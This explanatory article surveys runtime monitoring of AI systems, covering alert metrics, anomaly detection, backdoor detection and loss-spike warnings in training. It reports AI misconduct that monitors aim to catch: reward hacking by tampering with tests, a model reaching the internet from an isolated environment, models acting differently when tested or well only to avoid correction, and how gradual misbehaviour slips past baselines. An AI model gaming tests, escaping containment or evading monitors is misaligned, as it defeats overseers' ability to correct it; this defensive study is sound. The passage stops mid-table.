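# Monitoring AI systems during training and use so that people can intervene early

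## What it means to monitor an AI system while it runs

Runtime monitoring means watching an AI system while it trains or operates and alerting a person when something looks abnormal, so that the person can act before the problem does harm or ruins an expensive training run. Most of the watching is automatic. A monitor, which may be a simple rule, a statistic or another AI model, checks signals from the system to determine whether to raise an alert. The operator is the person who receives the alerts and has the authority to act on them.

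Pilots and nuclear plant operators have used arrangements like this for decades, but the practice is new for AI. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers and concluded that the field still lacks settled methods and a common vocabulary. They count almost any measurement of a system in use as monitoring. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) link monitoring more closely to intervention. They define human oversight as people monitoring what a system does and intervening when their judgment, a set criterion or the law requires it. Runtime monitoring in this narrower sense includes a person who can intervene.

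### How a large model is made and used

A large language model is a neural network made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well.

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of a model that sees "The quick brown fox" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. "Jumps" should get the highest probability. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text. For one token it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and for a passage it is the sum over all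 the tokens. If the model gave "jumps" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7 (with natural logarithms). At 0.01, it is about 4.6.

The training program then calculates the gradient, which shows for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved a little, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes this cycle of predicting, computing the loss, computing the gradients and updating the weights for a small model that learns from a single textbook. One pass through the cycle is a training step. The program also periodically saves a checkpoint, which *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) defines as a saved copy of the model at one moment during training. If the run goes wrong, engineers can restart from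 a checkpoint instead of from the beginning.

Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. A fault that nobody notices overnight can therefore waste a great deal of computing. Such faults are a normal part of training. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a practical account of training language models, says published research leaves out the sudden spikes in the loss, the debugging at two in the morning and a subtle bug in how the team had split the model's calculations across chips.

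After pretraining, developers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores each attempt as a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, a model learning to program might earn a reward when its code passes a set of tests, but it might also learn to tamper with the tests. Earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. People monitoring the run can miss it because the reward rises just as it would if the model were really improving.

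The weights normally stay fixed when someone uses the finished model. A chatbot takes in a message and generates a reply token by token. An agent is the same sort of model with software that gives it tools, such as a browser, a command line or a payment system, and it works through a task over many steps. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is text in a set format that the software carries out. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. As the model processes each token, it computes internal activations, numbers that pass from layer to layer and, unlike the weights, change with every input.

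OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, monitors its agents' internal activity, reasoning and tool use, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reported in the autumn of 2026. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on reinforcement learning runs and on use by its own staff, which it considered the riskiest work. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was also monitoring its most advanced models in most settings outside the company.

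### From a signal to a decision, and back

Suppose a garden-supply shop uses an AI agent to answer customer email. The agent can look up orders and issue refunds. It normally refunds about fifteen orders a day, mostly because something arrived broken.

The shop's owner watches one signal, the number of refunds in the past hour. The baseline is one or two, and the monitor is a rule that raises an alert when the count goes above a threshold of six. One Tuesday a delivery firm tells customers that their parcels will come a day late. Some of them forward the notice to the shop, and the agent mistakes it for a cancellation and starts issuing refunds. At 10:40 the count reaches seven, and an alert appears on the phone of Dana, the shift manager.

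Dana opens the log and reads the agent's chain of thought next to its tool calls, and after three minutes she understands the mistake. She could let the agent carry on, shut it down, or take away the refund tool and leave it answering mail. She intervenes by taking away the tool, because a mistaken refund is harder to fix than a late reply, and then cancelling the two refunds that the bank has not yet processed.

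In the evening she looks into why the monitor raised an alert only after seven refunds. A rule that flagged refunds issued without any request for money would have caught the first one. The old rule had also raised a false alarm in the spring, when the shop recalled a faulty hose and correctly issued dozens of refunds. She adds the new rule and a way to enter recalls into the monitor.

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a similar control loop, in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then watch the effects. They also point out that one loop can pass a problem to another. Dana, for example, can withdraw a tool but cannot retrain the model, so she would report the confusion to the company that supplies the model.

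A real case in September 2026 went through the same stages when a model at OpenAI found a way onto the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to OpenAI, as reported by a news agency in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened its safeguards.

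Some organisations have not worked out what to do after an alert. Rao and colleagues quote a participant in the NIST workshops who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

### Four practices that are easy to confuse with monitoring

Testing before release takes place in a controlled setting with tasks that the testers have chosen, so it cannot reproduce everything that real users will do. A model may also answer the same input differently on different occasions. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected when they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. As a result, test performance does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an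 example. When a few of the company's staff began to use a model built for long tasks, they saw failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it let a limited group back in. Testing and monitoring inform each other, but only monitoring could have caught these failures as they happened.

An audit examines records once the activity is over, but the line between auditing and monitoring is not always sharp. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that in March 2026 OpenAI was checking the work of its internal coding agents only after each session had ended, and sending suspicious cases to people. Such a check is an audit of that session, but it may still come early enough to count as monitoring for a pattern of misconduct that builds up over weeks.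 By October, according to NDTV Profit, the company had moved the check to the end of each turn of the agent's work.

A filter detects a harmful request or answer and blocks it, usually without alerting anyone. Filters are fast and inexpensive to run, and they may be enough for plainly forbidden content. They differ from monitoring because no person weighs the context, since many monitors can also stop things automatically. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated tracking that flags anomalies and then either halts the agent or passes the case to people. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's proposed practice for training runs does both at once, sending an urgent alert to whoever is on call and automatically pausing the affected run.

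When a person must approve every action, they review each step before it happens instead of responding to an alert. Dana could easily approve fifteen refunds a day, but she could not approve every order lookup and email, and a company with thousands of agents could not approve every action they take. Rao and colleagues cite computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring at scale, and approving every action is even more work. Some teams require approval only for certain actions, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025). Actions that nobody can undo are the obvious candidates, and Partnership on AI lists financial transfers and the deletion of records among them.

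### Counting what a monitor catches and misses

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which someone has to pick out the cues that point to a real problem from everything else. Four counts measure how well a monitor does this. Suppose that the garden shop, after its bad Tuesday, pays someone to read all 1,000 conversations the agent handled in a month and compare them with the monitor's alerts. The figures are invented.

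| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| No alert | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Recall, also known as sensitivity, is the share of real problems that the monitor flags: 15 out of 20, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 49 out of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem: 15 out of 64, or about 23%.
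- The base rate is how common real problems are among all the cases: 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. Dana's monitor has a false positive rate of only 5%, but more than three quarters of its alerts are false because harmless conversations outnumber bad ones by 49 to one. Precision therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor, and the same rule would have lower precision in a shop whose agent made fewer mistakes. Low precision matters because someone who gets mostly false alerts may start to answer them slowly or not at all (alarm fatigue). OpenAI recommends live monitoring with high recall, as The Indian Express reported, but high recall isn't enough on its own, since a monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall.

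The number of missed problems is the hardest to measure, because someone has to look for them among the cases that raised no alert. Few organisations have the resources to read all of those cases, so they usually read a random sample. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI takes a random part of the activity that its first monitor has let through and sends it for further review.

### The conditions for stepping in early

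Monitoring prevents harm only if five conditions hold: a sign appears before the harm, the monitor detects it, a person understands it in time, that person is allowed to act, and the action works. A correct alert is therefore not enough on its own. The conditions correspond fairly closely to five preconditions that Gaube and colleagues set out: the availability of information, its detection, its interpretation, the overseer's capability to act, and the feasibility of the intervention.

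Because every condition has to hold, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each p is the probability that one condition holds, given that the ones before it did. If all five are 0.9, early intervention succeeds about 59% of the time. Suppose the shop often has nobody on duty with the right to switch off refunds, so that p₄ drops to 0.5. Success then falls to about 33%. A monitor that never missed a sign would raise it only to about 36%, while a duty roster that restored p₄ to 0.9 would bring it back to 59%. These numbers are again invented, but the arithmetic is a reason to be careful with claims about monitoring that rest on recall alone. Recall covers only the first two conditions, and only partly, because the table of counts does not record whether the alert came before or after the harm.

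Some harms come without warning. For example, an agent might delete a customer database in a single tool call, with nothing odd in its reasoning beforehand. When there is a warning, the lead time is the time between the alert and the point when it is too late to intervene. People have to review the alert and decide what to do within that time. Dana needed three minutes because she could read the agent's reasoning, but she might have needed an hour if she had only had a refund count.

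An overseer needs both the access rights to intervene and the nerve to use them. Gaube and colleagues count willingness as part of an overseer's capability, along with authority and skill, and they warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. An operator who has to justify every pause to an impatient manager will probably pause less often.

Finally, the action has to work, and quickly enough. OpenAI has built a control that it says stops further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of the command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. That is short compared with the 18 minutes that passed in September before a person began to look, but nobody can take back an email that an agent sends in those 35 seconds.

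## What counts as an abnormality

People call an AI system's behaviour abnormal for at least four reasons, and a monitor built for one can miss the others. The garden shop has an example of each.

Behaviour is statistically rare when signals recorded outside the model, such as messages, actions and counts, take values that seldom occur in the baseline. The burst of refunds during the spring hose recall was rare in this sense, but the shop had ordered the refunds, customers were glad to get them, and the agent handled each one in the usual way.

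Behaviour breaks a written rule when a policy, contract or law forbids it. Suppose the shop requires every reply to quote the order number, and the agent omits it from a third of its replies. The omission is common and harmless, and the model produces those replies in the same way as the others.

Behaviour is harmful when it leaves someone worse off. An agent that copies a weedkiller dose from an outdated product sheet will ruin lawns, even if it gives the same dose every day, follows all its instructions and looks it up in the normal way.

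Finally, an output comes from an unusual internal process when the model computes it differently from similar outputs in the baseline. For example, the agent might grant a refund that the shop does owe, but only because an accident of training makes the model grant any request from a customer with a particular surname. The email, the reply and the refund would all look ordinary.

Real failures often meet several definitions at once, which is partly why people mix them up. The mistaken refunds on Dana's bad Tuesday were both rare and harmful. Researchers also define the terms differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates anomalies, which differ a lot from the other data but may come from the same source, from out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed,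 Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, counts anomalies as one type of out-of-distribution data, along with novel, corrupted and malicious inputs.

### Single, contextual and collective anomalies

A single anomaly stands out by itself, such as a sudden spike in the loss during training or a £4,000 refund from a shop whose most expensive lawnmower costs £600.

A contextual anomaly is a value that would be normal in other circumstances. Thirty refunds in a day is about what the shop expects during a recall, but it is a warning sign at any other time. The monitor can only distinguish these cases if it receives the context as an input, so Dana added a way to enter recalls.

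A collective anomaly is a group of events that are abnormal together, even though each is normal on its own. Suppose one night the shop's agent opens the customer list, copies it into a compressed file, creates a public link to the file and emails the link to an outside address. All four actions are routine for the agent, which opens the customer list hundreds of times a day, compresses files for the nightly backup, creates public links for the spring catalogue and constantly emails outsiders. A monitor that scores each action by how often it occurs would miss that the four actions together leak the customer list.

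A monitor has to score each action in light of the ones before it, because an action that is common overall can be abnormal in context. For example, creating a public link might make up one in every 50 of an agent's actions. If the agent has never, in 10,000 sessions, created a link to a file of customer records, then doing so is very unusual. However, many harmless sequences will also be new, because the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with length. With 20 kinds of action, there are 160,000 different sequences of four.

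### Measuring distance from a baseline

The simplest score for a single signal is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and the baseline average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the new value, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread. If the agent issues 15 refunds on an average day with a standard deviation of 3, a day with 21 refunds has a z-score of 2. If the counts follow a bell curve, a day at least that far from the average in either direction happens about once every 22 days, so it is little cause for alarm.

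Some abnormalities appear only when two signals are considered together. Suppose the shop also gets an average of 20 complaints about broken goods a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and that complaints and refunds tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. On Monday there are 28 complaints and 21 refunds, and on Friday there are 12 complaints and 21 refunds. Each count is two standard deviations from its average, but Friday is much stranger because refunds are above average while complaints are below average.

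The Mahalanobis distance, D, takes the correlation into account. For two signals with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation r, it is:

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

This gives (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or about 4.4, for Monday, so D is about 2.1. It gives (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or 40, for Friday, so D is about 6.3. If the two counts together follow a bell-shaped distribution, a day at least as unusual as Monday occurs about once in nine days, and a day at least as unusual as Friday occurs about once in 500 million days.

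With more signals, the formula becomes D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ). Here x is the list of signal values, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each signal varies and how each pair varies together. Researchers often apply the same formula to thousands of internal activations.

However, distance only helps if the chosen signals differ between normal and abnormal cases. Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Using the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's internal features to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of only 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its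 features for dogs and cats overlapped.

The classifier's own uncertainty is another popular score, with a similar flaw. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs can be very confident that an airplane is a dog, because its confidence reflects which of the two labels fits better. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. On average, the uncertainty scores also accepted more than 60% of the abnormal ones. Bigger models trained on more data do better, but on a difficult set of images, the largest model they tested had more than 5% error that no score based on its features could remove.

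### When the baseline moves

A baseline also goes out of date. Naveed and colleagues describe three ways this happens. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when the shop gets more questions about seeds in spring. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and right answers changes, for example when a new returns policy means that the same email needs a different reply. In label drift, the model's outputs change, for example when the share of emails the agent answers with a refund rises from 5% to 8%. People often don't find out the right answers until much later, if at all, so monitoring teams track the inputs and outputs as a stand-in for accuracy.

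A continuously updated baseline adjusts to gradual misbehaviour as well as to legitimate change. If the shop's agent issues 2% more refunds every week, after six months it will issue about 25 a day. That is a z-score of 3.4 against the original average of 15, but only about 0.4 against the average of the preceding four weeks. A fixed baseline would catch this drift, but it would also raise an alert every spring.

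Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a statistical model that tracks fast, ordinary variation in how a system interacts with its surroundings separately from slow changes in the risk from its data, hardware and model. They support the design with theorems that hold under stated assumptions and an illustrative example, which do not show that the separation works in practice.

### Why a strange input can look likely

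Training a generative model on normal data and flagging the inputs it rates as improbable can fail badly as a way to detect abnormalities. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model rated the house numbers as more probable than new photographs of the kind it was trained on. The house numbers scored 2.39 bits per dimension and the familiar kind scored 3.46, on a measure of loss where lower means more probable. Two other types of generative model gave the same result. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate the CIFAR-10 photographs as more probable.

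The most probable outcome can still be strange. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, and it comes up heads 60% of the time on average. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, but there are so many mixed sequences that a real series of tosses almost always has roughly 60 heads, and anyone who saw 100 would suspect a trick. Simple, smooth images may be a little like the run of heads, and *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) notes that the reversal is most pronounced when the training images are more complex than the strange ones.

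Li and colleagues argue more generally that whether an input is strange depends on how probable it is under some other source compared with the normal one, and that a model of the normal data gives only half of that comparison. In their example, normal values centre on 0 and strange values on 2, with the same spread. A perfect model of the normal values assigns −2 and 2 the same low probability. But 2 is about seven times as probable under the strange source as under the normal one, while −2 is about 400 times as probable under the normal source as under the strange one.

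Researchers have tried many fixes for this paradox since 2018, including correcting for an input's complexity and comparing two models. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several of them and still treats the paradox as a limit on the whole approach. Its own method keeps many internal likelihood values instead of one total, and judges inputs in batches. *OOD Detection with immature Models* found that partly trained models match or mostly beat fully trained ones at detection. Using partly trained models can only partly fix the problem, because Nalisnick and colleagues had found the paradox throughout training.

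*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) adds noise to each input before scoring it, with more noise the less the input resembles a stored set of normal examples. This puts the scores back in the expected order on standard tests. The method still works when the model receives only meaningless noise in place of the image, so its success probably comes mostly from the comparison with the stored examples. All of this evidence is about images. But a language model's loss also measures improbability, and a page that repeats one word a thousand times would have a very low loss even though it is abnormal.

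### Outputs that arise for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks directly for unusual processes inside a model. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, written at the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety. He imagines a diamond in a vault and an AI model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In all the training examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. One day the model predicts an equally normal picture, but only because a thief will have swapped the diamond for a fake.

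The proposal is to explain the model's behaviour on trusted examples and then test whether the same explanation covers each new case. An unusual input may not trigger an alert, since the model may handle it in the usual way, and an ordinary input may trigger one. Christiano hoped that this test would also expose a model that behaves well during training solely to avoid correction, then misbehaves in use.

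Suppose, as a simplification, that a behaviour has four causes, which account for 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% of the trusted examples. Nobody knows which causes are legitimate, but the developers are sure that illegitimate ones account for less than 2%. The first three causes account for 99%, so they might be the only legitimate ones. The method therefore flags any new case that depends entirely on the fourth cause, which may be sensor tampering or a rare but innocent way for a diamond to stay put.

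ARC acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would prove impossible. He also saw that if nobody tried to rob the vault during training, the detector would flag a clever new defence against a robber as well as tampering, because both would be equally unfamiliar. To tell them apart, he suggested using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. With a real defence, both readings have the same cause, the safe diamond, whereas a thief has to fake each reading separately.

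When Christiano posted the piece on a forum (paulfchristiano, 2022), a reader replied that in most important cases, people want a system to act for unusual reasons. This objection is serious because people use advanced AI partly to get solutions they had not thought of. It is also unclear how finely to divide reasons. For example, a model that behaves well in training and badly later, both times to gain influence, might have one reason or two.

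Experiments have used statistical measures of abnormality instead of searching for explanations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with correct answers and tested them on harder questions with both sets of names. The Mahalanobis distance of the activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Results varied widely between tasks, and on Llama, detectors averaged 0.93 for addition but 0.49 for questions about city populations, which is no better than guessing. Switching methods seldom helped when detection was poor, because most detectors that read activations made the same distinctions.

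*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares new outputs with a small set of trusted examples, using losses rather than activations. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each trusted example and each new output changes. If a new output depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. The method flags outputs whose losses correlate weakly with those of the trusted set.

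They tested it on models with backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on a different behaviour. One model had a simple text trigger. Another produced a hateful reply whenever the user's biography implied they were a software engineer. The researchers had trained a third to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. The table gives the AUROC on Gemma 2-2B for their method and for two activation-based detectors, including TED, the strongest competing method in these three tests.

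| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | Attribution to trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are strong results, but the method needs much more computation than reading the activations once, and it needs examples in which people trust the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Detection got only gradually worse when up to 5% of these trusted examples contained the same trigger. In separate tests on image models, the best version that judges inputs one at a time scored 0.93 when attackers had corrupted 5% of the training data, and 0.63 when they had corrupted 0.1%. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 on this scale. No one has shown that a planted backdoor is a good stand-in for deception that a model develops by itself. Keenan and colleagues use backdoors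 because researchers cannot reliably produce that kind of deception.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a model learning to program improves by one percentage point a day for weeks, then jumps from passing 40% of its tasks on Monday to 65% on Tuesday. The jump is rare, but the pass rate would be the same whether the model had learned a useful general method or had learned to tamper with the tests. Looking for unusual internal processes may not settle the matter, because a newly learned method is also a new process.

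Christiano suggests that for some uses it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and apply extra oversight to it. An alert about a sudden gain is then only a reason to investigate. The operator could rerun the tasks with tests that the model cannot edit and, if the gain is real, reset the baseline so that later scores at the new level do not raise more alerts. A real gain may still need attention, because a model that has become much better at programming may also have become better at breaking into computers, and safeguards chosen for the weaker model may no longer be enough.

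Reward hacking can start out abnormal and become normal during training. Suppose tampering with the tests first appears in one attempt in 1,000. It earns a high reward, so training makes it more common, until it accounts for 95% of attempts. A monitor that compares each attempt with the previous day's would flag the first few cases and then gradually stop. Eventually it might flag the honest solutions, which are now only one in 20. A baseline fixed at the start of the run would still mark the tampering as abnormal, but it would also mark many of the changes that training is supposed to produce.

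A rule against editing the tests works equally well whether 0.1% or 95% of attempts break it, and the harm, a model that cannot do its job, grows as the behaviour spreads. Comparing new attempts with a trusted set of honest solutions might also keep working, provided nobody adds unchecked solutions to the set. Rarity is most useful at the beginning, when someone who reads the first alerts can write a rule or collect examples before the behaviour becomes part of the baseline.

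### Anomaly detectors and trained classifiers

An anomaly detector needs only normal cases for training, so it can flag a kind of misbehaviour the first time it happens, even if nobody anticipated it. But it cannot distinguish misbehaviour from harmless departures from the baseline, and it will miss misbehaviour that was already in the baseline, like the wrong weedkiller dose. A classifier trained on labelled examples of misbehaviour, such as an activation probe trained on examples of deception, can do both. It can also identify the type of problem, which saves the operator time, and it keeps flagging the problem however common it becomes.

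Abnormalities are easier to detect when people know what kind to look for. When Li and colleagues limited the Mahalanobis distance to the features most useful for detecting one kind of strange image, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. In one model, however, the features that were best for one kind of strange image made the detector worse at finding others.

Classifiers have the same trouble with anything unlike their examples. Li and colleagues trained one to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and gave it a third category, "something else", with cups and skyscrapers as the examples. It put bottles and cans in the third category, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like keyboards and porcupines. A classifier trained on last year's reward hacks could miss a new one in the same way, particularly one that closely resembles honest work.

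The two approaches can use the same method. Keenan and colleagues point out that users can add any examples of misbehaviour they have collected to the detector, which would then treat an output as more suspicious if its loss rises and falls with the losses on those examples.

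## Numerical warning signs in a training run

During pretraining, anomaly detection mostly uses a few numbers that the training program records at every step. They reflect whether the calculation and the machines are working properly more than how the model behaves. Several developers have published what they saw in these numbers and how they responded.

### What each number means

The loss should fall fast at first and then more and more slowly, with small wobbles because every step uses a different batch of text. Healthy curves are so regular that one run can serve as the baseline for another. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on training six language models, compares four trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. After the engineers divided each model's loss by its final value, the four curves nearly coincided, although the models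 differed almost tenfold in size. A sharp, temporary jump above the expected curve is called a loss spike, and a loss that climbs and stays high is called a divergence.

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A gradient with two entries, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. A high norm means that a small change to the weights can change the loss on the current batch a lot. Training programs commonly clip the gradient, which means shrinking every entry in proportion when the norm exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1, the program would divide both entries in the example by 5.

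Very large activations are a bad sign because computers store numbers with limited precision and represent small differences less accurately when the numbers are large. Zhang, Roller and colleagues reported in *OPT* (2022) that the loss of Meta's 175-billion-weight model tended to diverge when the activations of its final layer spiked.

Throughput, the number of tokens the system processes per second, depends more on the machines than on the model. A single slow chip can hold up thousands of others waiting for its results. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model with 405 billion weights, also describes a daily 1–2% swing in throughput caused by midday heat. A monitor with a tight threshold would need to account for the time of day.

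Many hardware faults are obvious because they stop the job. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reported faults almost every week on a cluster of 480 chips. Silent data corruption, which *TrainSDC* (2026) defines as a hardware fault that produces a wrong result without an error signal, is harder to catch. The paper cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that it could affect training at their scale every one to two weeks. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a study of real faulty machines, found that the errors within a step were small compared with the gradient norm, so a monitor that tracks only the norm may miss them. The size of an error is also a poor predictor of the harm it does. *TrainSDC* found that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage.

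*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes that when a training signal jumps, the program should check it by repeating the step with the same data and weights. A healthy machine should reproduce the jump, so a different result suggests a fault. The check takes only one extra step, but it would miss a fault that repeated itself exactly.

### How a loss spike unfolds

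Most large language models learn with an optimiser called Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight:

v ← βv + (1 − β)g²

step = η × m / (√v + ε)

Here g is the latest gradient for that weight, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The closer β is to 1, the more slowly v changes.

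Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, trace loss spikes to how slowly v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, adapts. Their argument starts with a single weight in a valley of the loss with curvature λ. A plain gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the distance grows when ηλ exceeds 2. If ηλ is 1.5, the factor is −0.5, and the weight crosses the bottom but ends up closer to it. If ηλ is 2.5, the factor is −1.5, and each step lands further up the opposite side. The loss grows with the square of the distance, so it more than doubles with each of these steps. Under Adam, leaving momentum aside, the effective learning rate is about η/√v, so it rises as the gradients shrink.

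At first the loss falls steadily. As some layers finish learning, their gradients shrink and v shrinks with them, until the steps are long enough to overshoot and the gradients start to grow. A larger v would shorten the steps, but with β at 0.999 each new gradient contributes only a thousandth of the average, so the overshooting continues and the loss rises sharply. Eventually the gradients are large enough to raise v, the steps shrink and the loss comes down again. In one very simple simulation by Bai and colleagues, v took 63 steps to catch up after the limit was crossed.

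*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) describes a related process in a real training run of a model with 546 billion weights. The gradients in some early layers had fallen below ε, so those layers barely changed. When a batch then required them to change, their gradient norm rose one step before the loss did. The steps in those layers went from almost nothing to full size, which made the next gradients larger still. The run recovered from most spikes within about a dozen steps. Sometimes the loss did not return to its earlier level, which the theory does not explain, but Molybog and colleagues suspect that the early layers had changed too much. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the mechanism behind spikes in large pretraining runs as an open problem.

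The largest model in *K2-Horizon*, with 375 billion weights, had spikes of both kinds. One raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and had no visible effect on training. Another raised it from 0.9 to 5.4. The loss then stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still high when the run went back to a checkpoint about 2,100 steps before the spike. The second pass over the same steps went smoothly.

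The gradient norm gave little warning of these spikes. A norm one standard deviation higher than usual nearly doubled the odds that a spike would begin within the next ten steps, but the rise may already have been part of the spike. Norms from 11 to 100 steps before a spike had no measurable connection with it. An automatic control might be able to respond within ten steps, but a person hardly could.

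Some runs never recover from a jump in the loss. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports jumps after which the loss stayed high, so the rest of the run would be wasted if nobody noticed. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied "time-bomb spikes", which appear after a long stretch of apparently healthy training and are never followed by recovery. They link these spikes to the scores that the model's last layer gives to each possible next token. Only the differences between scores matter, but under the Adam optimizer all the scores can drift upwards together. As they grow, rounding can erase the differences between them. In a common 16-bit number format, 100.1 and 100.2 both round to 100, although 1.1 and 1.2 remain distinct.

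In the experiments, this rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, so tracking it might reveal a coming failure much earlier than tracking the gradient norm. However, the models were small, with at most 1.4 billion weights, and were trained at deliberately high learning rates.

### A running z-score on a short series

*K2-V2* (2025), a report on an earlier model from the same university, scores each loss against its recent history with a sturdier version of the z-score:

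z = (x − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here x is the new loss, m is the median of the recent losses, and MAD (the median absolute deviation) is the median distance of those losses from m. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when values follow a bell curve. A single extreme value hardly moves a median, so an old spike has little effect on the baseline. A score above 5 counts as a spike.

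Suppose a monitor compares each loss with the previous seven losses, and the first seven are 2.00, 2.02, 1.99, 2.01, 1.98, 2.00 and 2.01. At step 8 the model gets a batch of badly scanned legal documents, which are hard to predict but harmless. At step 10 a real divergence begins.

| Step | Loss | m | MAD | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.09 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 6.1 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 0.01 | −0.7 |
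| 10 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 1.3 |
| 11 | 2.04 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 2.06 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 3.4 |
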